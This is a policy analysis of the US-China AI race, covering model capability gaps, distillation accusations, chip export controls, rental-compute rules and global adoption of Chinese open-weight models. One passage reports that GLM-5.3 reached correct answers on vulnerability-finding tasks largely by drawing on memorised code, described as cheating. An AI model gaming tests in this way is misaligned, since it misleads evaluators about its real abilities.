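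This lead may not have lasted long. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and got complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), compared with 56 (14 per cent) for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. These rates should not be compared with the joint test's 20 out of 41, because the set-ups may differ and the leading models in July included newer ones than Mythos Preview.

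Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The security company Irregular found the model could complete three of 13 multistage attacks at least once. That was a record for an open-weight model, but it was part of a progression Irregular had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

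Irregular also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code memorised in training played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen the same in closed models, so memorisation inflates scores for both open and closed models. V8 is open-source too, which is a reason not to rely heavily on ExploitBench alone. Barry's index draws on more tests, so six to seven months seems the better estimate for GLM-5.3.

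Later Chinese models have probably improved further. On Moonshot's own test of recently discovered flaws, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 85.7 per cent and K3.1 Pro 90.5 per cent. Moonshot removed the cybersecurity material from the training of the version it planned to publish, and that version still solved 81.0 per cent. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test may have only 21 tasks, in which case the model solved two fewer after the removal.

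### Engineering and compute

Chinese developers have got a lot out of little compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which is much less certain, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Moonshot's model came out three months after GPT-5 and scored within 5 points of it, using about a sixteenth of the compute if those estimates are right.

Comparing models trained with about the same amount of computation is fairer. Alibaba's Qwen3 (the July 2025 version) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) each took slightly under 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3 scored 145.3 on the ECI and gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6. The margins of error overlap a little, and OpenAI kept its best methods for other models, but the comparison hardly suggests that Chinese engineers are worse at using chips.

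Kimi K3 shows how such savings work. It is a mixture-of-experts model: its weights are divided into many groups, called experts, and software picks a few of them for each token, or piece of text. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reports that K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. Of its 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion are active at once, or just under 4 per cent. At two operations per weight, a token takes about 208 billion operations, compared with 5.6 trillion if it used every weight.

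Moonshot also changed how information passes between the layers of the model. It estimates that these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning extra compute and data into ability.

But efficiency doesn't remove the need for compute. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts quoted in Exame think American companies used their access to Nvidia's chips to raise performance at a higher cost, while Chinese companies chose smaller, more economical models that may perform less well. Moonshot's two big advances in 2026 both followed the American approach. K3 was much larger than earlier Chinese models, and K3.1 Pro kept the same design but used far more compute in the later stages of training, which raised its score on Artificial Analysis's index by 11 points. If Chinese models catch up this way, a chip shortage should hold them back, and Z.ai has reportedly already delayed releases because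 of one.

American companies can also adopt the efficient methods that Chinese developers publish and run them on more chips. Better engineering in China can therefore raise the Chinese score without closing the gap for long.

### Distillation

The most disputed explanation for Chinese progress is the distillation of American models. SCSP relays Anthropic's claim that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes at least 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These minimums add up to slightly more than the total. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release.

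Such traffic can look ordinary. Anthropic says Alibaba's exchanges took place over 45 days in April, May and June 2026, through almost 25,000 accounts. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a keen programmer might have. Many customers also connect through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. Some of those customers may only want to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

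The figures come from a competitor of the accused companies, and outsiders don't have the records needed to check them. The US government has made similar accusations. After K3 came out, the White House accused Moonshot of training on an Anthropic model's answers, according to Inc. Russia. In September, ABC News reported that the United States was accusing China's AI developers of "industrial-scale distillation".

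Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Moonshot had not commented publicly on Anthropic's accusation by late July. SCSP mentions a denial by Alibaba, but it concerned a separate allegation about supplying chips.

If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 44.8 million exchanges would contain about 90 billion, less than 1 per cent of the 10 trillion tokens in a large training run. Distillation on that scale could not supply a frontier model's general knowledge. But the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and use tools, need far less data, and good examples from a stronger model are most valuable there. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's impression that K3 was closer to the frontier in its later training than in its basic training. He concluded that distillation from Claude was clearly part of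 the story but "nothing close to the whole story".

The number of exchanges doesn't match the ranking of the companies either. DeepSeek had the fewest by far, yet its model came closest to the American models on LiveBench. This is only weak evidence against the importance of distillation, because the counts are minimums, cover different periods and leave out exchanges with other American models.

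SCSP acknowledges that the curves of test scores cannot settle the question. They show when a developer reached a score but not how. A company that copies an American model has to wait for it to come out, so it follows a few months behind. A company that works everything out for itself but has fewer chips may be just as far behind, and its curve would look the same.

Low training compute doesn't prove originality either. If Qwen3 was trained on an American model's outputs, its compute figure leaves out the compute used to train that model, and Alibaba's engineers would look more efficient than they were.

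Seeing what happens when copying gets harder would be more informative. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and American companies increasingly hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months. But Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas chips at almost the same time, so if Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

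### How certain the direction is

The narrowing since 2023 is beyond reasonable doubt, because a fall from 26 points to single digits is much larger than any plausible error. The later movements are less certain. In April 2026, Epoch AI's margins for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro left the gap between them uncertain by about 3 points either way. If other gaps are equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the margin for a change between two gaps is:

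√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4 points

The widening from 3 to 9 points during 2025 was probably real, because it is larger than that and Tveit Ihle also found it using a different method. The narrowing from 9 to 5 points by July 2026 could conceivably be chance, although LiveBench and UK AISI's cyber tests also show a narrowing.

The evidence that the lead widened in November comes mainly from one index whose makers had just changed their method. The widening probably reflects a real American advance, but a burst of releases doesn't establish a trend. K3 fell from third to ninth place in two months, and about five weeks later its successor was fourth. Qian describes the opposite mistake in Washington, where many people are in some ways still reacting to the shock of R1 and keep hearing that China is catching up, whatever the test results.

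Since R1, Chinese models have usually lagged American ones by four to seven months. If Chinese developers match Claude Fable 5.2's November 2026 level between March and June 2027, the lag will have stayed within that range. If they take until the autumn, the American lead will have grown.

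## Denying AI chips to China or selling them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips may go to China. A company that wants to export a restricted chip applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application with other agencies. BIS almost always refuses applications that face a "presumption of denial", while those reviewed case by case have a real chance of approval. Under the "foreign direct product rule", American law also applies to chips made abroad using American technology, such as those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

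### What China could buy from 2022 to 2025

BIS imposed its first countrywide controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Although its stated concern was military, the rule covered every buyer in China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that a ban on military buyers alone would achieve little, because Beijing has a policy, called military-civil fusion, of making sure that its armed forces can use the best commercial AI.

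The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for arithmetic and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek relied on H800s for its V3 and R1 models. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for treating link speed as a chokepoint and for overlooking that a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

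Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that in October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and began to rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The new test covered the H800, which does as much arithmetic as the H100. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The H20 does far less arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is more useful for running models than for training them.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, Biden's last major rule, would have set up worldwide licensing tiers and controlled the weights of some closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to JD Supra (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

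The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chips in China. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and in August the Chinese government reportedly told companies to stop ordering the chip.

| From | Best Nvidia AI chip legally on sale in China |
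|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No limit |
| October 2022 | H800 |
| October 2023 | H20 |
| April 2025 | None comparable to the H20 |
| July 2025 | H20 |
| January 2026 | H200, with a licence |

### The H200 licences

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by introducing case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, while AMD's competing MI325X only just qualifies, with 20,919.

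The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users
- shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States
- the buyer will screen its own customers, to keep banned users from reaching the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States.

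Only exports from the United States qualified. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from anywhere else, so Nvidia first had to bring the H200s from Taiwan to America, where the government charged a 25 per cent tariff on them.

By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to records released by Brian Mast, the House committee chairman, and described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If all the approved chips were as powerful as the H200, their total computing power would equal that of everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

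None of them had shipped by May. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The $2.4 billion cannot include most of the chips in Hong Kong, because 600,000 chips would then have sold for only $4,000 each, far below any plausible price.

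On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, told AFP that Nvidia seemed to want to reassure regulators. Nvidia's board had just set up a committee on export compliance.

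Beijing's resistance seems at least as important as political pressure in Washington. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, said China had largely refused H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Washington's pressure may explain the timing of the announcement, but Beijing's limits better explain why so few chips had arrived by then.

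### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company, rented early access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for" a company with headquarters in China, but left unclear whether that included renting. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not covered, because the provider ships nothing to the user. By October 2026, rented chips supplied roughly a fifth of the compute available to Chinese users.

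BIS changed its policy on 19 November 2026 and now requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this threshold to 758 H100s or H200s, or 223 of the newer B300s. By the same method, 86 of Nvidia's Rubin chips would exceed it.

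That is a small cluster by current standards. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed would take a little over five months to train Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. Moonshot's later models are much larger. The limit restricts serving users less, because a company can do that from many small sites. However, sites that share their workloads count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit just by dividing a large cluster between buildings.

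The seller must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the Chinese use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will decide applications case by case, so it could still approve many.

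A Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States, for example in Virginia, because those chips have never been exported. This is a large gap in the rule, which also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users.

The legal basis for restricting chip rentals is uncertain too. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over rented chips. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now argues that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023 if they are a data centre's main users. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls several of BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

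WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to introduce its own rule.

### Who wants denial and who wants sales

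Supporters of denying China chips include the think tank CNAS, Anthropic, Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. Like Chhabra in his Senate testimony, they see chips as the input China lacks most. They add that during the shortage, every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies.

The conservative think tank American Compass argues in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* that Western companies have repeatedly entered the Chinese market hoping to become indispensable, but China has learned from them and then favoured its own suppliers. The paper's examples include solar panels and telecommunications. American Compass therefore wants to ban sales of both advanced chips and the machines that make them.

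Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling. In April 2026 he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 policy, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

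Ron Wright, co-founder of an AI business coalition, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that foreign sales pay for American research and that a ban gives Huawei customers whose money and experience help it improve. He says developers then write software for Huawei's chips, governments buy the systems that run it, and American companies find it hard to return. Supporters of sales hope that developers who keep using Nvidia's chips will also keep using its CUDA software. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this view, as Anthropic has in the opposite one.

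The disagreement is mostly about chips that are one or two generations old. Wright accepts controls on the most sensitive technology, and Trump has supported keeping Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips from China while selling the older H200. On 3 December Huang told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies.

### What happened to each argument in the H200 case

The argument that Chinese sales fund research looks weak at present. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, when it made a profit of $65.3 billion. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Kress replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, Nvidia would have the same money for research without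 China. Once supply catches up with demand, losing Chinese sales would reduce its revenue.

Kress's answer also supports the claim that chips sold to China come at the expense of other buyers. So does Nvidia's decision in March to use TSMC capacity for Rubin chips when H200 sales stalled. CNAS doubts that any exporter could credibly certify that its sales to China don't affect American supply, since all AI chips depend on the same scarce factories and memory.

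But neither side had in mind what happened in Hong Kong, where 600,000 H200s made with silicon and scarce memory were stuck in storage. American companies lost whatever Nvidia could have made for them with those materials, and China did not gain the computing power.

China's shortage of compute is real, but part of it in 2026 was Beijing's choice, which complicates the claim that compute is what China lacks most. Chinese companies clearly wanted H200s, but their government kept most of them out, apparently because it was willing to accept a shortage to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

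Beijing's choice to block H200s is probably the best evidence that selling them could slow Huawei. If they posed no threat to Chinese chipmakers, Beijing would have had little reason to block them. In the short term, though, Huawei cannot meet demand even within China, so many H200s would fill orders that Huawei could not. Selling chips to weaken Huawei also works only while Beijing lets Chinese companies buy them.

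The argument about software was hardly tested, because so few chips arrived. CNAS thinks chips alone do not create lasting dependence. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's software, after years of using Nvidia's, suggests that a determined customer can switch, but it doesn't show what less prominent developers would do if they could choose freely.

### Signs that the controls have slowed China

Estimates cited by American Compass put China's output of Huawei's Ascend chips at about 800,000 in 2025. American production was equivalent to about 18 million Ascend 910Cs. Only two of 22 notable Chinese models were reportedly trained on Chinese chips. Controls on chipmaking machines probably explain more of the production gap than controls on chips do. Limits on chip sales make it harder for China to fill that gap with imports.

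The delays reported at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and those that Moonshot reportedly expects if it loses its overseas compute, are consistent with this account. DeepSeek's market share collapsed in 2025 after it ran short of H20 chips, according to reports that American Compass cites. Such reports often depend on unnamed sources, and a company may prefer to blame a shortage for a delay that has other causes.

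In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that Huawei's individual chips were still a generation behind America's and that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. After BIS released the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to the Indian Express article *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Ren may have hoped that modesty would discourage further controls. Lau's remark seems more telling, since the president of a listed company has good reason to reassure investors.

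### Capable models, smuggled chips and substitutes

DeepSeek built R1, the standard example of a strong model made despite the controls, using H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed. R1 is therefore better evidence that the rule was flawed than that a developer managed without good American chips.

The Indian Express describes a study of newer, leading Chinese models that found numerical patterns in their published weights. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, the export controls failed badly and the developers still depended on the restricted chips, which would make it harder to argue that chips matter little.

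Smuggling weakens the controls too. Epoch AI's central estimate is that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China about two-thirds as much compute as Chinese companies legally owned. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, illustrates how hard it is to keep restricted chips out of China. It was a major Nvidia customer and faces allegations that it helped provide such chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure.

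On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies from South-East Asia on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The allegations remain unproven. If they are true, the chips went first to a buyer in a country where Nvidia could sell freely, and a check at the time of sale might have found nothing wrong. Almost a year passed between the handover to the Justice Department and the listing, and a company could keep buying chips in that time.

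China is also replacing American chips faster than some supporters of denial expected. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would make 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, which American Compass cited as a sign of weakness. Epoch AI estimates 430,000, but these chips rely on foreign memory, so Chinese factories are only partly responsible for this output.

Jin and colleagues looked for a broader reaction by counting how often developers "forked" online repositories related to language models, or made copies to work on. In the weeks around major American policy events, the average rose by 0.143 forks a week per repository among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

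Jin and colleagues describe this as an association and do not claim that the controls caused it. Chinese developers may have become more interested because good new models appeared around the same time. The shift in research seems more important than the forks because it took real work, while forking takes almost no effort.

### The missing comparison

Chinese officials were already worried about their lack of high-end chips in 2017, so some of the effort to replace American chips would have happened without the controls. The controls may have made that effort larger or more urgent, but production figures cannot show by how much, because nobody can observe what China would have produced without them.

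The export rules have also changed too often to allow a clear comparison of Chinese models before and after any one of them. Chips last for years, and companies stockpile them when they expect a ban, so a model released after one rule may reflect the effects of an older one. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, for example, but had used a type of chip that Nvidia could sell to China only until late 2023.

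A rough calculation can at least indicate how much might be at stake. CNAS cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If a developer's lag depended only on compute, extra chips would move it forward by:

months gained = 12 × ln(new compute ÷ old compute) ÷ ln(4.5)

The Institute for Progress's estimate of China's total compute for October 2026 is 4.6 million H100 equivalents. If all 880,000 licensed chips matched the H200, they would have raised that total to about 5.5 million, a gain of about 1.4 months under the formula. Doubling China's compute would gain about 5.5 months, close to the usual lag of Chinese models since R1.

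These figures are probably too high for models, because developers can also catch up through better methods or distillation and would use many of the chips to serve customers. They leave out what China could gain from running more copies of its models. Still, they suggest that the H200 licences alone would not have ended the American lead, and that much larger sales might have reduced it considerably.

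The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence because it affects some Chinese companies much more than others, although American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Moonshot depends heavily on overseas compute, while DeepSeek is installing Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. If Moonshot slows down in 2027 and developers with their own chips do not, the loss of rented compute will be a likely cause.

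### Three bills in the defence bill

Congress may soon write much of this policy into law. On 4 December 2026, Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include three bills on chip exports in the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for the last half century.

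The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the version that lawmakers circulated in November as a permanent ban. The two accounts may refer to different drafts. Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House added provisions against remote access through overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bills as of November. A statutory ban would make it harder for a president to reverse course, as Trump did with the H20.

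The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad be trackable. In one method, a server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, an answer that arrives within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 300 kilometres from the server.

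Critics cited by CSIS worry that smugglers could fool such checks with relays or artificial delays. A delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so it would not help a chip in China pass as one in Singapore. The critics' other objection, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

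Cost is a weaker objection. CSIS estimates that the chips' software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, though companies would also have to pay for compliance staff. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software, which can track where chips are.

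The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. It would have American officials first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose American controls on foreign companies if necessary. The bill matters to the dispute over chip sales because a ban on American chips helps Huawei less if Huawei cannot get the equipment to expand. According to American Compass, 70 per cent of ASML's sales of older lithography machines in 2024 went to China, and SMIC depends on such machines for its best chips.

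The cost would fall largely on allies. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Lawmakers have softened a provision that would have banned foreign companies from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Under the current text, ASML and others could keep repairing them with American permission, so the bill's effect on existing Chinese production would depend on how often Washington grants it.

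## The lead in worldwide use

Some officials judge the contest with China by how much of the world runs on American chips and models. Foreign Policy's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) reported that David Sacks made this case in May 2025, when he attacked Biden's AI Diffusion Rule for holding back American technology "all over the world". On this view, a country can lead with a slightly worse model if more people build on it.

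### How use could turn into power

Wide use is supposed to lead to further use. Programmers learn one supplier's tools and keep using them, other companies write software that works with them, and moving to a rival then takes time and money. Sales also pay for research and bigger factories. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* adds that no single Western market has enough demand to match China's scale, so American companies need customers in allied countries too.

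The supplier's government may also gain leverage, because it can threaten to cut customers off. The threat is about as strong as the harm a customer would suffer before finding a substitute:

leverage ≈ harm per month × months needed to switch

Switching chips can take years, as DeepSeek's slow move from Nvidia to Huawei shows. Few foreign buyers could switch to Huawei even if their software were ready, because Huawei cannot meet demand within China.

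Models are easier to replace. The blog post *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* points out that someone can use ChatGPT today and Claude tomorrow, and that customers stay more because of contracts and links to a company's other software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the food delivery company DoorDash told two House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one built into a larger system could take up to six months. The Pentagon needed a little over seven months to stop using Claude. Switching seems to be difficult mostly because of what customers build around a model.

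Leverage also depends on what the customer holds after a cut-off:

| Product | What the supplier can withhold | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | New chips, repairs, software updates | Chips already installed |
| Closed models | All access, within a day | Its own data |
| Open-weight models | Later versions | The weights it has downloaded |

A foreign government may prefer an open-weight model even if a closed one is better. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding the weights can use a model on its own terms, since no vendor can withdraw it. The US government probably strengthened that preference in June 2026, when it reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days.

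China has had some success in setting standards. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from Congress's US-China commission (USCC), reports that the AI industry has widely adopted Chinese advances in model design and training. This gives Beijing little leverage, because anyone can use a published method without permission. Nvidia gets much more leverage from CUDA, because it decides which chips CUDA supports.

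*Two Loops* also argues that cheap open models help spread AI through Chinese factories and robots, which then produce data that American companies cannot easily get. If so, China gains mainly from use at home, since a copy of a Chinese model running on an American company's servers need not send anything back to its developer.

### Users, downloads, tokens and revenue

China had more AI users than the United States in November 2025, according to Microsoft's figures, but a lower rate of use. China blocks American AI services, so people there would mostly use Chinese ones however good the American ones were. Counting users in countries where both are available would be a better measure of worldwide leadership.

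Chinese open-weight models also get more downloads than American ones, though the gap is smaller than headlines usually suggest. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing such models, puts the Chinese share at 41 per cent over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share at 36.5 per cent for February 2025 to February 2026. For the year to August 2025, The Decoder reported only 17.1 per cent for China and 15.8 per cent for the United States.

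The ratio of Chinese to American downloads rose only from 1.08 to 1.12 in half a year. This ratio is a safer comparison than China's share of downloads, which only appeared to more than double. The newer percentages probably leave out models from individuals or groups with no clear country. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads to those models, so China's 41 per cent and America's 36.5 per cent cannot both be shares of all downloads.

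Downloads are also a poor measure of who uses the best models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date, and that no model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, hardly affects the total. A company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of people, while an automated system may download the same small file every day.

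Research papers are better evidence of developers' habits. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that among papers using a single family of models, 22.0 per cent chose Alibaba's Qwen, 1.9 per cent Google's Gemma and 0.7 per cent OpenAI's gpt-oss. Qwen made up 49.9 per cent of the open-weight choices, and all Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent. This implies that about 44 per cent of these papers used an open-weight model and about 27 per cent used a Chinese one. Closed models, which are mostly American, were still more common.

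The share of tokens comes closest to measuring actual use, and is the measure the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan proposed. The best public data come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That puts the Chinese share between 30 and 60 per cent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combined data on downloads, derived models and token use, and found that Chinese open models overtook Western ones in the summer of 2025 and then pulled further ahead.

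OpenRouter's figures could understate Chinese use because they leave out companies that run models on their own machines. They could also overstate it, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare prices and switch. Many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic instead, and the figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's app. The figures therefore describe one part of the market, where China is doing very well.

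The United States has its biggest lead in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese firms can earn this little while their models handle so many tokens because they charge less per token. If each country's models served half the tokens and the American ones cost ten times as much per token, American companies would collect 91 per cent of the money.

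American companies need that income to pay for their data centres and chips. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) argues that cheap Chinese models endanger the return on that investment. If many customers left, the American lead in compute could eventually shrink too. Chinese developers have a similar problem, since they give their models away. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether their business strategies are viable in the long term.

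### The House report of 20 November 2026

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on China and homeland security, published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined where Chinese open-weight models come from, how developers train them, how companies obtain them and whether American companies had a good alternative.

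The investigation began in April with letters to the rental platform Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the letters asked the companies why they had chosen Chinese models and about their contact with the developers. The chairmen wrote to DoorDash in July. They obtained documents, written answers and briefings from all three companies, received classified briefings, and consulted AI developers, security executives, federal agencies and academics.

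Bot Mutiny describes what companies disclosed about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American providers' servers. These power an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another customised version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This became public only after an outside developer recognised the Kimi model. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them.

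The chairmen reached five conclusions:

1. American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to trace.
2. Price, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models, and American firms also sell training data to Chinese developers.
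4. Beijing deliberately spreads open-weight models to make other countries dependent, and the developers have begun to charge for them.
5. The security risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The evidence for the second conclusion is strong. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The chairmen cite two sources for the third conclusion. One is a September advisory on distillation from three US security agencies, and the other is a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese developers.

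The first conclusion is harder to quantify, because three companies can show how businesses use Chinese models but not how many businesses use them. The chairmen call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The chairmen also took advice from American AI developers, who compete with the Chinese ones.

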